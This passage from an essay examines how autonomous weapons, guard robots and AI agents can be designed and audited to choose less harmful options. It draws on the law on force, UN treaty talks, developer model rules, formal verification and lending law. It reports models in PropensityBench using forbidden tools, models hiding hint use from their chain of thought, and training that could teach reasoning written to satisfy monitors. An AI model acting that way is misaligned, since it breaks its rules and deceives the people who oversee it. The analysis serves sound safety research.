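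Arkin's first reason already has a partial test, because remote drone pilots aren't in danger either. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes, some of them by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. This doesn't refute Arkin, since some attackers may have meant to hit civilians, and the figures don't compare drones with crewed aircraft. But the attacker's safety clearly doesn't produce restraint unless someone also wants restraint and builds it into the system.

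An owner may also want the robot back, since a large military drone can cost tens of millions of dollars. Suppose the guard robot's owner makes it count its own destruction as a loss of 0.2, and using the stun device raises the chance of destruction by 0.5. The penalty for using the stun device is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same as the human guard's, and the robot shoots. Even an owner who doesn't care about the cost might want the robot to protect itself, because a wrecked robot can't protect the bystander. Omohundro's argument about self-protection applies to the robot whether or not anyone programs the tendency in.

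Cheap drones avoid this problem because they are expendable. But the cheapest ones carry only explosives, so they can't stop someone by less harmful means.

Arkin wrote in a 2017 collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) that ethical software for the battlefield was probably a decade or two away. He has also supported a moratorium on deploying battlefield robots until they can meet international standards.

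### Judgment and dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed the moratorium. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he partly agreed with Arkin, accepting that robots wouldn't kill out of revenge or panic and might use less force because they don't need to defend themselves. But he doubted that they could judge proportionality, which depends on common sense, understanding why people are behaving as they are, and seeing the larger picture.

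Human Rights Watch made a similar case in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), and applied it to policing as well as war. It argued that an autonomous weapon couldn't read the subtle cues that show whether force is necessary, judge whether that force is proportionate, or calm someone down by talking to them so that killing is a last resort.

The last of these points concerns less harmful alternatives. An officer who can't talk to a frightened man with a knife has lost the option most likely to leave everybody unhurt. Technology has weakened this point more than the others, since a robot with a loudspeaker and a language model can hold a conversation. But a fluent conversation in an office is poor evidence that the robot can calm an armed man.

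The argument about context is harder to settle. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from someone else. Lazar's rule about doubtful threats suggests that a robot that can't tell which should give more weight to the man's interests, and Arkin's robot can do so. But this works only if the robot detects its own uncertainty. A robot that mistook him for an attacker with high confidence would shoot him, and the same mistake would be repeated at every checkpoint that used the same software.

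Heyns and Human Rights Watch also object on grounds of dignity. They argue that no one should die because of a calculation by something that can't understand what a life is worth. A human making the decision might see the target as a person and choose not to fire. This objection would remain even if robots were more accurate than soldiers and killed fewer people.

It isn't obvious that a frightened conscript firing into a doorway shows his victim more respect than a robot would. If robots halved civilian deaths, banning them to protect dignity would mean accepting the extra deaths, and the people who died would have had reason to object to the ban. The dignity objection is more persuasive where robots and soldiers perform similarly. It is also weaker against a robot that carries only a stun device, because that robot isn't deciding who dies, except in the rare case where the shock kills.

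### Who has the duty

A machine can't stand trial. Arkin agrees with his critics that a human must always bear responsibility for what an armed robot does, but that leaves open which human should be held responsible.

The law already places the duty on many people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Under the United Nations principles, superior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officers under their command were using force unlawfully and did not do all they could to stop it. Obeying an order to kill is no defence if the officer knew the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse. The superior who gave the unlawful order is responsible in any case.

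For a guard robot, the duty to find a gentler option would fall on different people at different times:

| When | Who | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Years before | Designers and buyers | Equipment, harm weight, how long the robot searches |
| Hours before | Planners | Where the robot goes, what information it starts with, who is on call |
| During the incident | Operator, if there is one | Whether to approve, stop or take over |

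The operator is the easiest person to blame but may have the least control. In UNODA's collection, Arkin describes a human as still in the loop, so to speak, because a commander has to define the robot's mission. The commander does define it, but a mission such as "keep intruders out of the building" leaves the software to choose between a stun device and a gun. An operator who has three seconds to approve a shot also has no time to look for less harmful alternatives.

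Critics of autonomous weapons worry that no one will be held responsible for a wrongful killing. The operator may not have expected the robot to shoot, the programmer may not have known about the building, and the commander may have relied on the manufacturer. The Gibraltar judgment helps somewhat, because the European Court of Human Rights held the state responsible for a badly planned operation without finding any one soldier guilty. But that reasoning wouldn't be enough to convict an individual, and it doesn't apply to private companies in the same way.

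One of the UN principles requires governments to make sure that nobody punishes an officer for refusing an unlawful order to use force, or for reporting other officers who use it unlawfully. This protection has no obvious counterpart for machines yet. A developer who scores every unfinished task as a failure during training does roughly the opposite, since the agent loses points each time it declines.

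### The UN talks

Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties, who decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The effort failed, and activists especially blamed Russia and the United States. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, and that Israel was also opposed.

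The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so the result could be a binding protocol or something voluntary. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in the Los Angeles Times that governments had only agreed to keep talking, for the fourteenth year.

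The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The proposed ban would remove many of the questions above, because if no machine may choose to attack a person, nobody has to program one to choose the least harmful attack.

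The talks concern *lethal* weapons, so a robot with only a stun device might fall outside the rules even if its shocks sometimes kill. The convention also covers only armed conflict, not ordinary policing or private security, where a guard robot would work. Whatever the experts produce by 2028, the existing law on force applies until then.

### Written rules for software agents

For a task such as freeing up space on a server, the most detailed rules on how an AI agent should choose its actions are the ones that AI developers write for their own models. No treaty covers such a task, though the law of negligence or contract may decide who pays if the agent deletes the wrong files. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and priorities it wants the model to have. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revises every few months.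 The rough comparison below uses the Model Spec as it stood at the end of 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing harm | Consider probability, severity, reversibility, how many people it affects, and consent | Never assist certain severe harms; otherwise balance risk against helpfulness |
| Side effects | Stay within the task and the authority given | Avoid side effects the user hasn't accepted, and tell the user about them |
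| Irreversible steps | Take special care before destructive actions, and pause there if anywhere | Prefer methods that are less disruptive and easier to reverse |
| Asking first | Find ways to ask without stopping all work | Ask when a wrong guess would cost more than the question |
| Objecting | Raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for authority, or decline | Raise concerns or decline; don't act as an enforcer of law or morality |

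The two have a lot in common. Either would lead an agent to archive the files instead of deleting them, if it thought of archiving. Anthropic's advice to propose alternatives comes closest to a duty to look for gentler options, because an agent has to think of an alternative before it can propose one.

Neither document contains anything like a harm weight. Most of the factors on Anthropic's list contribute to expected harm, but the model has to combine them by judgment. This avoids the false precision of a formula but makes it harder to check whether the model got the answer right. A written rule also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since many models in PropensityBench used tools they had been told were forbidden.

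Anthropic also says that its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The public rules therefore may not fully describe how a model built for a military customer would behave. This matters because, as Mother Jones reports, the Pentagon has used Claude in the war against Iran.

### Less drastic isn't always less harmful

Suppose an agent doing a company's accounts finds what looks like fraud against pensioners. It could tell the manager who assigned the work, decline to continue, or write to the police. If only harm to the pensioners mattered, writing to the police might be the best choice, especially if the manager is involved. But OpenAI's Model Spec treats whistleblowing on the agent's own initiative as outside its role. Anthropic's constitution allows that it might be justified in principle, but says Claude should basically rule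 it out for now, because the model's judgment isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

Under the law on force, police officers start with the methods that hurt people least, whereas developers expect an AI agent to start with the methods that depart least from what they and its users have authorised. The order is usually the same, since raising a concern is both mild and authorised, but it differs in the fraud case.

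There is a good argument for the developers' order, at least while agents make frequent mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles a million sets of accounts, 100 of which contain serious fraud. It catches 99 percent of the frauds and wrongly suspects 1 percent of the honest companies. If it reported every suspicion to the police, it would make 99 correct accusations and 9,999 false ones. A manager who knows the business could dismiss most of the false alarms in a few minutes each.

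The argument depends on the error rate and on whether the agent has someone honest to tell. If the agent wrongly suspected only one honest company in a million, about 99 percent of its accusations would be correct, and silence would be much harder to defend. An escalation channel that leads outside the manager's department would help at either error rate. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude use such a channel if someone with the authority to set it up has done so.

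### When doing nothing is worse

Declining is the last resort in both the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and it can look safe. Under the Model Spec, the model should default to inaction if two rules at the highest level conflict. Under the constitution, a refusal can never break the *hard constraints*, a short list of absolute bans on things like helping to create biological weapons. The practical advantage of rules that only ban actions is that an agent can always obey all of them at once by doing nothing.

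But Anthropic also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and in many jobs inaction does damage. For example, a full server may reject customers' orders until someone frees up space.

Asking first has the same problem on a smaller scale. It is worth waiting for an answer if

(chance the person would object) × (harm that objecting would prevent) > (cost of waiting).

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the company still needs the old files, and replacing them would cost $100,000. Deleting them without asking then has an expected cost of $5,000. If waiting an hour for an answer would cost $500, the agent should ask. If the server is about to fail and waiting an hour would cost $20,000, an agent that considered only those two options would delete the files. Moving them to rented storage for $50 would avoid both costs and let the company decide about the files the next day.

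Reversible actions are valuable in these cases because they let an agent act now and leave the final decision to a person. But they aren't always available, and they can do harm before they are undone. Suspending a customer's account is easy to reverse, but it could leave her unable to buy medicine that evening.

Stopping a task halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. Suppose an AI agent has moved half of a hospital's appointments to a new system when it finds that the new system shows some patients' records to the wrong doctors. If it stops there, neither system has the full list, and patients will arrive for appointments that nobody expects. Finishing the move and restricting access to the records, or moving everything back, would probably do less harm than stopping, even though stopping requires no further action. The agent should still tell someone immediately, and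 it would have done better to check a few records before moving the first appointment.

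## How can designers check that less harmful options are considered?

Under rules such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, an agent should prefer reversible steps, but the rules don't help if the agent never thinks of one. Designers therefore have to examine which options the agent listed, what it expected from each and how it chose between them. The outcome alone won't show whether an agent that deleted a company's files missed the option of archiving them, misjudged it or gave the files too little weight, and an agent that did archive them may have come across that option by luck.

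### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

Testers can try only some of the situations an agent might face. *Formal verification* goes further by proving that a program meets a precise specification. In *model checking*, one form of formal verification, software checks that a given property holds in every state that a model of the program can reach.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) used model checking on an agent that controls an uncrewed vehicle. The agent normally follows plans that its programmers wrote. If none of them works, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The designers rank ethical concerns by seriousness in advance, and the planner labels each new plan with the concerns it might violate. To compare two plans, the agent ignores the violations they share and prefers the plan whose worst remaining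 violation is less serious. If the worst ones are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives the example of an aircraft that is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site.

| Plan | Concerns it might violate (5 is the most serious) |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
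| Land in a field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent chooses the road. The field with power lines puts infrastructure at risk too, but it also endangers objects on the ground.

In another example, an intruding aircraft keeps heading straight for the agent's aircraft. The agent turns right, as the rules of the air require, then breaks the rules by turning left, and finally returns to base. The model checker explored every way the emergency plans could succeed or fail, which took 54 states and less than half a minute for each property. Whenever the agent violated a concern, every plan it hadn't yet tried violated one at least as serious.

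*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a further check on the emergency landing. Dennis and Fisher added an empty field, where landing violates nothing, and varied which of the four plans were available. The aircraft landed on the road only when the empty field was unavailable.

This is a strong result about how the agent chooses among plans, but it establishes very little about how the planner finds them. The 2016 paper claims only that the agent picks, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". If the planner has an old map and never suggests the empty field, the agent lands on the road and still passes the check. In the earlier paper, the researchers wrote stand-in planners by hand for each example. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis mentions a later robot whose ethical software can generate its own alternatives.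 That should help, but the proof still wouldn't cover alternatives that the software fails to generate.

The planner's labels can also fail to distinguish a less harmful option from a more harmful one. They record that a plan might violate a concern, but not how probable or severe the violation would be. A planner that labelled every risk of death would give the guard robot's stun device and its gun the same label, and the robot might pick the gun. The designers could set the planner to ignore small risks, but they would have to decide what counts as small.

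The ethical rules themselves may be wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a program for a smart home that followed the *principle of double effect*, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers gave a value of −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity, and 10 to people being safe. In a fire at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Turning them on counted as a bad means to a good end, so the house wouldn't evacuate anyone. The designers hadn't noticed this when they wrote the rules. A check that the house always evacuates people during a fire can expose the mistake, but only if somebody thinks to run it.

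These agents are fairly short programs with explicit beliefs and plans. A language model's choices depend on billions of numbers, and no model checker can work through all the states it might reach. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the older kind of agent for a robot's main decisions, partly because engineers can verify it. A designer could combine the two by having a language model propose and label the plans and a verified program choose among them. The program would choose reliably from the plans it was given, but the language model could still omit a less harmful option or label it wrongly.

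### Three versions of one scenario

To test the search itself, designers can run the same scenario in three versions and change only the less harmful option. For the server task, the versions would be:

1. The company has no cheaper storage.
2. It has cheaper storage, and the instructions mention it.
3. It has cheaper storage that the agent can find, but the instructions don't mention it.

If the agent archives the files in version 2 but deletes them in version 3, it probably didn't think of the storage. If it deletes them in version 2 as well, it either misjudged the storage or gave the files too little weight. An agent that refuses to delete the files in version 1, where it has nowhere to move them, may not need the storage to behave well.

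Earlier experiments mostly left out version 3. Wiser Human told its models about the escalation channel, and PropensityBench gave its models the safe tool by name, so neither shows whether a model would have found a less harmful option on its own.

Mentioning the storage could also hint that the testers want the agent to use it. To control for this, the testers could mention a useless option in the other two versions, such as a storage account that is already full. They should also run each version several times, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt.

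In a hypothetical audit, an agent handles 200 cases like version 3, each with a less harmful option that would work well enough. The agent must list its options and rate them before acting.

| Step | Cases that pass | Cases that fail | Remedy for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the less harmful option | 150 of 200 | 50 unlisted | A better search, such as a checklist of tools and people to ask |
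| Rates it as adequate | 120 of 150 | 30 misjudged | Better information about how well gentle options work |
| Takes it | 108 of 120 | 12 outweighed | A higher harm weight, through the objective or further training |

The agent takes the less harmful option in 54 percent of cases and fails to in the other 92. More than half of those failures happen because the less harmful option is never on the list of options it considers.

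Fixing the search wouldn't prevent all 50 of those failures, because the agent would still misjudge or reject some of the options it now listed. If the later rates stayed the same, a perfect search would lead to

200 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 144

good outcomes, or 36 more than before. Perfect ratings without a better search would add 27, and a high enough harm weight would add 12. These figures are probably optimistic for the search, since an option that is hard to think of may also be hard to judge. They may be pessimistic for the harm weight, because an agent that cares more about harm has more reason to keep looking.

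The agent might have rejected some of the 50 unlisted options even if it had listed them. The auditors could check by rerunning those cases with the option and accurate estimates supplied. If the agent then took the option in 35 cases, a low harm weight would be the cause in the other 15, and would explain at least 27 of the 92 failures instead of 12.

Requiring a list may change what the agent does. If the agent behaves worse without that requirement, the audit will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. The designers could then easily improve its behavior by requiring the list in ordinary use too.

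### Reading the model's reasoning

The audit depends on what the agent writes, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If the agent writes that it could archive the files and then rejects the idea as too slow, that is good evidence that it considered archiving them, but weaker evidence that it rejected the option because it was too slow.

Researchers often study this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2025 in which models often relied on such hints without mentioning them.

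*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives figures for several open-weight reasoning models that received misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the final answer left it out 55.4 percent of the time. In 11.8 percent of all the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. If models rarely admitted something only in the answer, someone who read just the answers would miss about

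0.118 + 0.882 × 0.554 ≈ 61 percent

of the cases. Someone who also read the reasoning would miss about 12 percent. So auditors should ask for the full reasoning, not a summary that the agent writes afterwards.

Using a hint is different from considering an option, so the same percentages may not apply, but the explanations could. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) suggests that some information may bias a model's reasoning without appearing in it, or that a model may use it implicitly. For example, normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, and a model diagnosing thyroid disease might use the right ones without mentioning the patient's sex. Similarly, a server agent might dismiss the archive because similar transfers in its training data were slow, without ever mentioning the archive.

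Written reasoning may also become less useful. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Korbak and colleagues (2025) hold that people can monitor models this way by luck, and that it may not last. One danger is training that rewards a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If developers rewarded long lists of gentle alternatives, a model could learn to decide first and write the list afterwards. Another danger is *latent reasoning*, in which a model works through intermediate steps as numbers without turning them into words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five conditions for useful monitoring, with an indicator for each so that outsiders could tell when a condition stops holding. The first condition is that the written reasoning exists and that the model needs it for complex problems.

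Designers can test whether an agent's list of options affects its decision by editing the list. They could pause the server agent halfway through its reasoning, add archiving the files to its options and let it continue. If it then archives the files, the option's absence probably affected its original choice. If it deletes them whatever the list contains, the list is a poor guide to how it decides.

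### A legal duty to look for alternatives

US lending law offers a model for making companies search for less harmful options. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a lender can be liable for a policy that puts one group at a disadvantage, even if the policy applies the same rules to everyone and nobody intended the disadvantage. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes three steps in such a case. First, the rejected applicant shows a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women. The lender then replies that it needs the policy for a legitimate purpose, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, a policy that serves the purpose equally well with a smaller disparity.

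This closely resembles the necessity condition, with disparity between groups as the harm. It matters for lending software because equally accurate models can treat groups very differently. In an invented example, 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay a loan.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 70 | 60 |
| Women approved | 40 | 50 |
| Loans not repaid | 10 | 10 |
| Good applicants rejected | 10 | 10 |

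Both models classify 180 of the 200 applicants correctly, and the lender makes the same number of bad loans with either. But the gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points with model 1 and 10 with model 2, so a lender that stopped searching after finding model 1 would be doing needless harm.

According to Laufer and colleagues, Black and colleagues studied the legal implications and want the company, rather than the person suing it, to be responsible for searching for less harmful options. That seems sensible, since a rejected applicant usually has neither the lender's data nor the means to train a rival model. A customer whose files an agent has deleted is in a similar position.

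Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a way to search for models with less disparity. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method considers *linear classifiers*, which add up points for things like income and debt and approve anyone above a cutoff. An optimisation program looks for the points that produce the least disparity while limiting how often the model approves people who won't repay and rejects people who will. Given enough time, programs of this type can also prove that no other linear classifier within those limits has less disparity on the same data.

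Some lenders search less systematically. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few people described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1 or 2 percent. Methods varied widely between companies, and participants complained that regulators had given them no concrete guidance.

### Why a better score isn't enough

Laufer and colleagues show that a court can't identify a genuine alternative just by measuring accuracy and disparity on existing data. Suppose a lender has old records showing who repaid and a newer list of applicants. Someone could propose a rule that approves exactly the people in the old records who repaid, and everyone on the new list. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new list, but it would be useless to the lender.

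No court would accept that rule, but less obvious versions of it are harder to reject. A flexible model can memorise its data and then do badly with new applicants. Developers normally test for this on data they have kept aside, but by the time a case reaches court, the lender and its critics have already seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court has to judge whether the alternative would probably work in future, using a standard of reasonableness that favours simpler models.

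The lender also doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, if an AI agent always deletes files, its records contain nothing about how well archiving would have worked.

Searching for the best alternative can also take too long. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a model with less disparity at a given level of usefulness is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method is fast for every case. They don't think this excuses lenders from searching, because a lender doesn't need the best model to improve on the one it has. In their experiments, randomly generating similar models sometimes produced one that had less disparity on new data and was no less useful.

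### The doctrine in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped using the doctrine in lending. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from the regulation on equal access to credit. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB argued that the act's wording addresses the basis for a decision rather than its effects, and that the old standard might require lenders to balance race in unconstitutional ways.

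Two banking regulators had already dropped disparate impact from their examinations, as ABA Banking Journal reported in *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026). Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August.

The doctrine still applies under other laws. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* points out that the new rule, which took effect in July, doesn't change state laws or the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations, but that wouldn't overturn the court's decision. So the change matters most for credit cards, car loans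 and other borrowing that doesn't involve a home.

The CFPB's changes may not last. Two organisations sued to stop them on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them. The legal duty to search for less harmful options is weaker than it was when Black and colleagues wrote, but the search techniques still work, and a company can use them whether or not a regulator asks.

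### Who decides what is adequate?

In the invented audit, someone had to decide that all 200 cases contained an adequate less harmful option. That decision affects the result as much as the agent's behaviour does. Suppose the less harmful option takes an hour longer in 60 of the cases. A developer who considered that too slow could remove those cases from the audit, along with any failures in them.

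Regulators disagreed about whether alternatives must be equally effective. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that the housing department refused to require this, while some guidance on credit did. In cases involving the finance companies of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB identified alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. Its approach there resembles weighed necessity, while the credit guidance resembles strict necessity.

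A developer benefits from a strict standard for what counts as an alternative, because its system will then be found to have missed fewer of them. The people at risk have the opposite interest. A public authority should probably set the standard for a guard robot, since neither the intruder nor the bystander chose the robot. For the server, the company that owns the files can decide how long it is willing to wait, unless deleting them would also hurt its customers.

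Whoever decides whether an agent fails by overlooking a less harmful option that takes an hour longer should do so before seeing the agent's results. Auditors could also report the failures under several standards. If an agent misses many less harmful options that work exactly as well as the one it took, it hardly matters whether the slower ones count too.

### How much can a finite search show?

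A lender that builds 3,000 models at random and finds none better than its current one has learned something. If one in every thousand possible models were better, the chance of missing them all would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

The lender can therefore be fairly confident that better models are rarer than that. But if its method could produce a million models, hundreds of better ones might still exist. The calculation also applies only to the kind of model that the method produces. For example, an agent that compares 3,000 ways of deleting files will not find the option of archiving them.

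Statistical tests have a similar limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a test of whether the data contradict the assumption that no less discriminatory alternative exists. If they don't, there may be no such alternative, or there may be too little data to detect one.

Even an exhaustive search covers only a limited set of options. The optimisation program can prove only that no linear classifier is better on one set of data, and the model checker can prove only that no plan on the aircraft's list is less bad. Lazar's example of the hidden button shows why it would be unreasonable to demand proof that nothing better existed.

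A designer can more plausibly claim that a competent search wouldn't have found anything better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes proposals to limit the time and resources spent searching for fairer lending models.

Other people also need a chance to prove the designer wrong. In a lending case, the applicant can propose an alternative after the lender has defended its policy, and one good alternative is enough to defeat that defense. To allow the same for AI agents, designers would have to record the options each agent listed, its estimates, how long it searched and why it stopped. If an agent deleted a customer's files, the customer could then check whether the agent had looked at the company's other storage.
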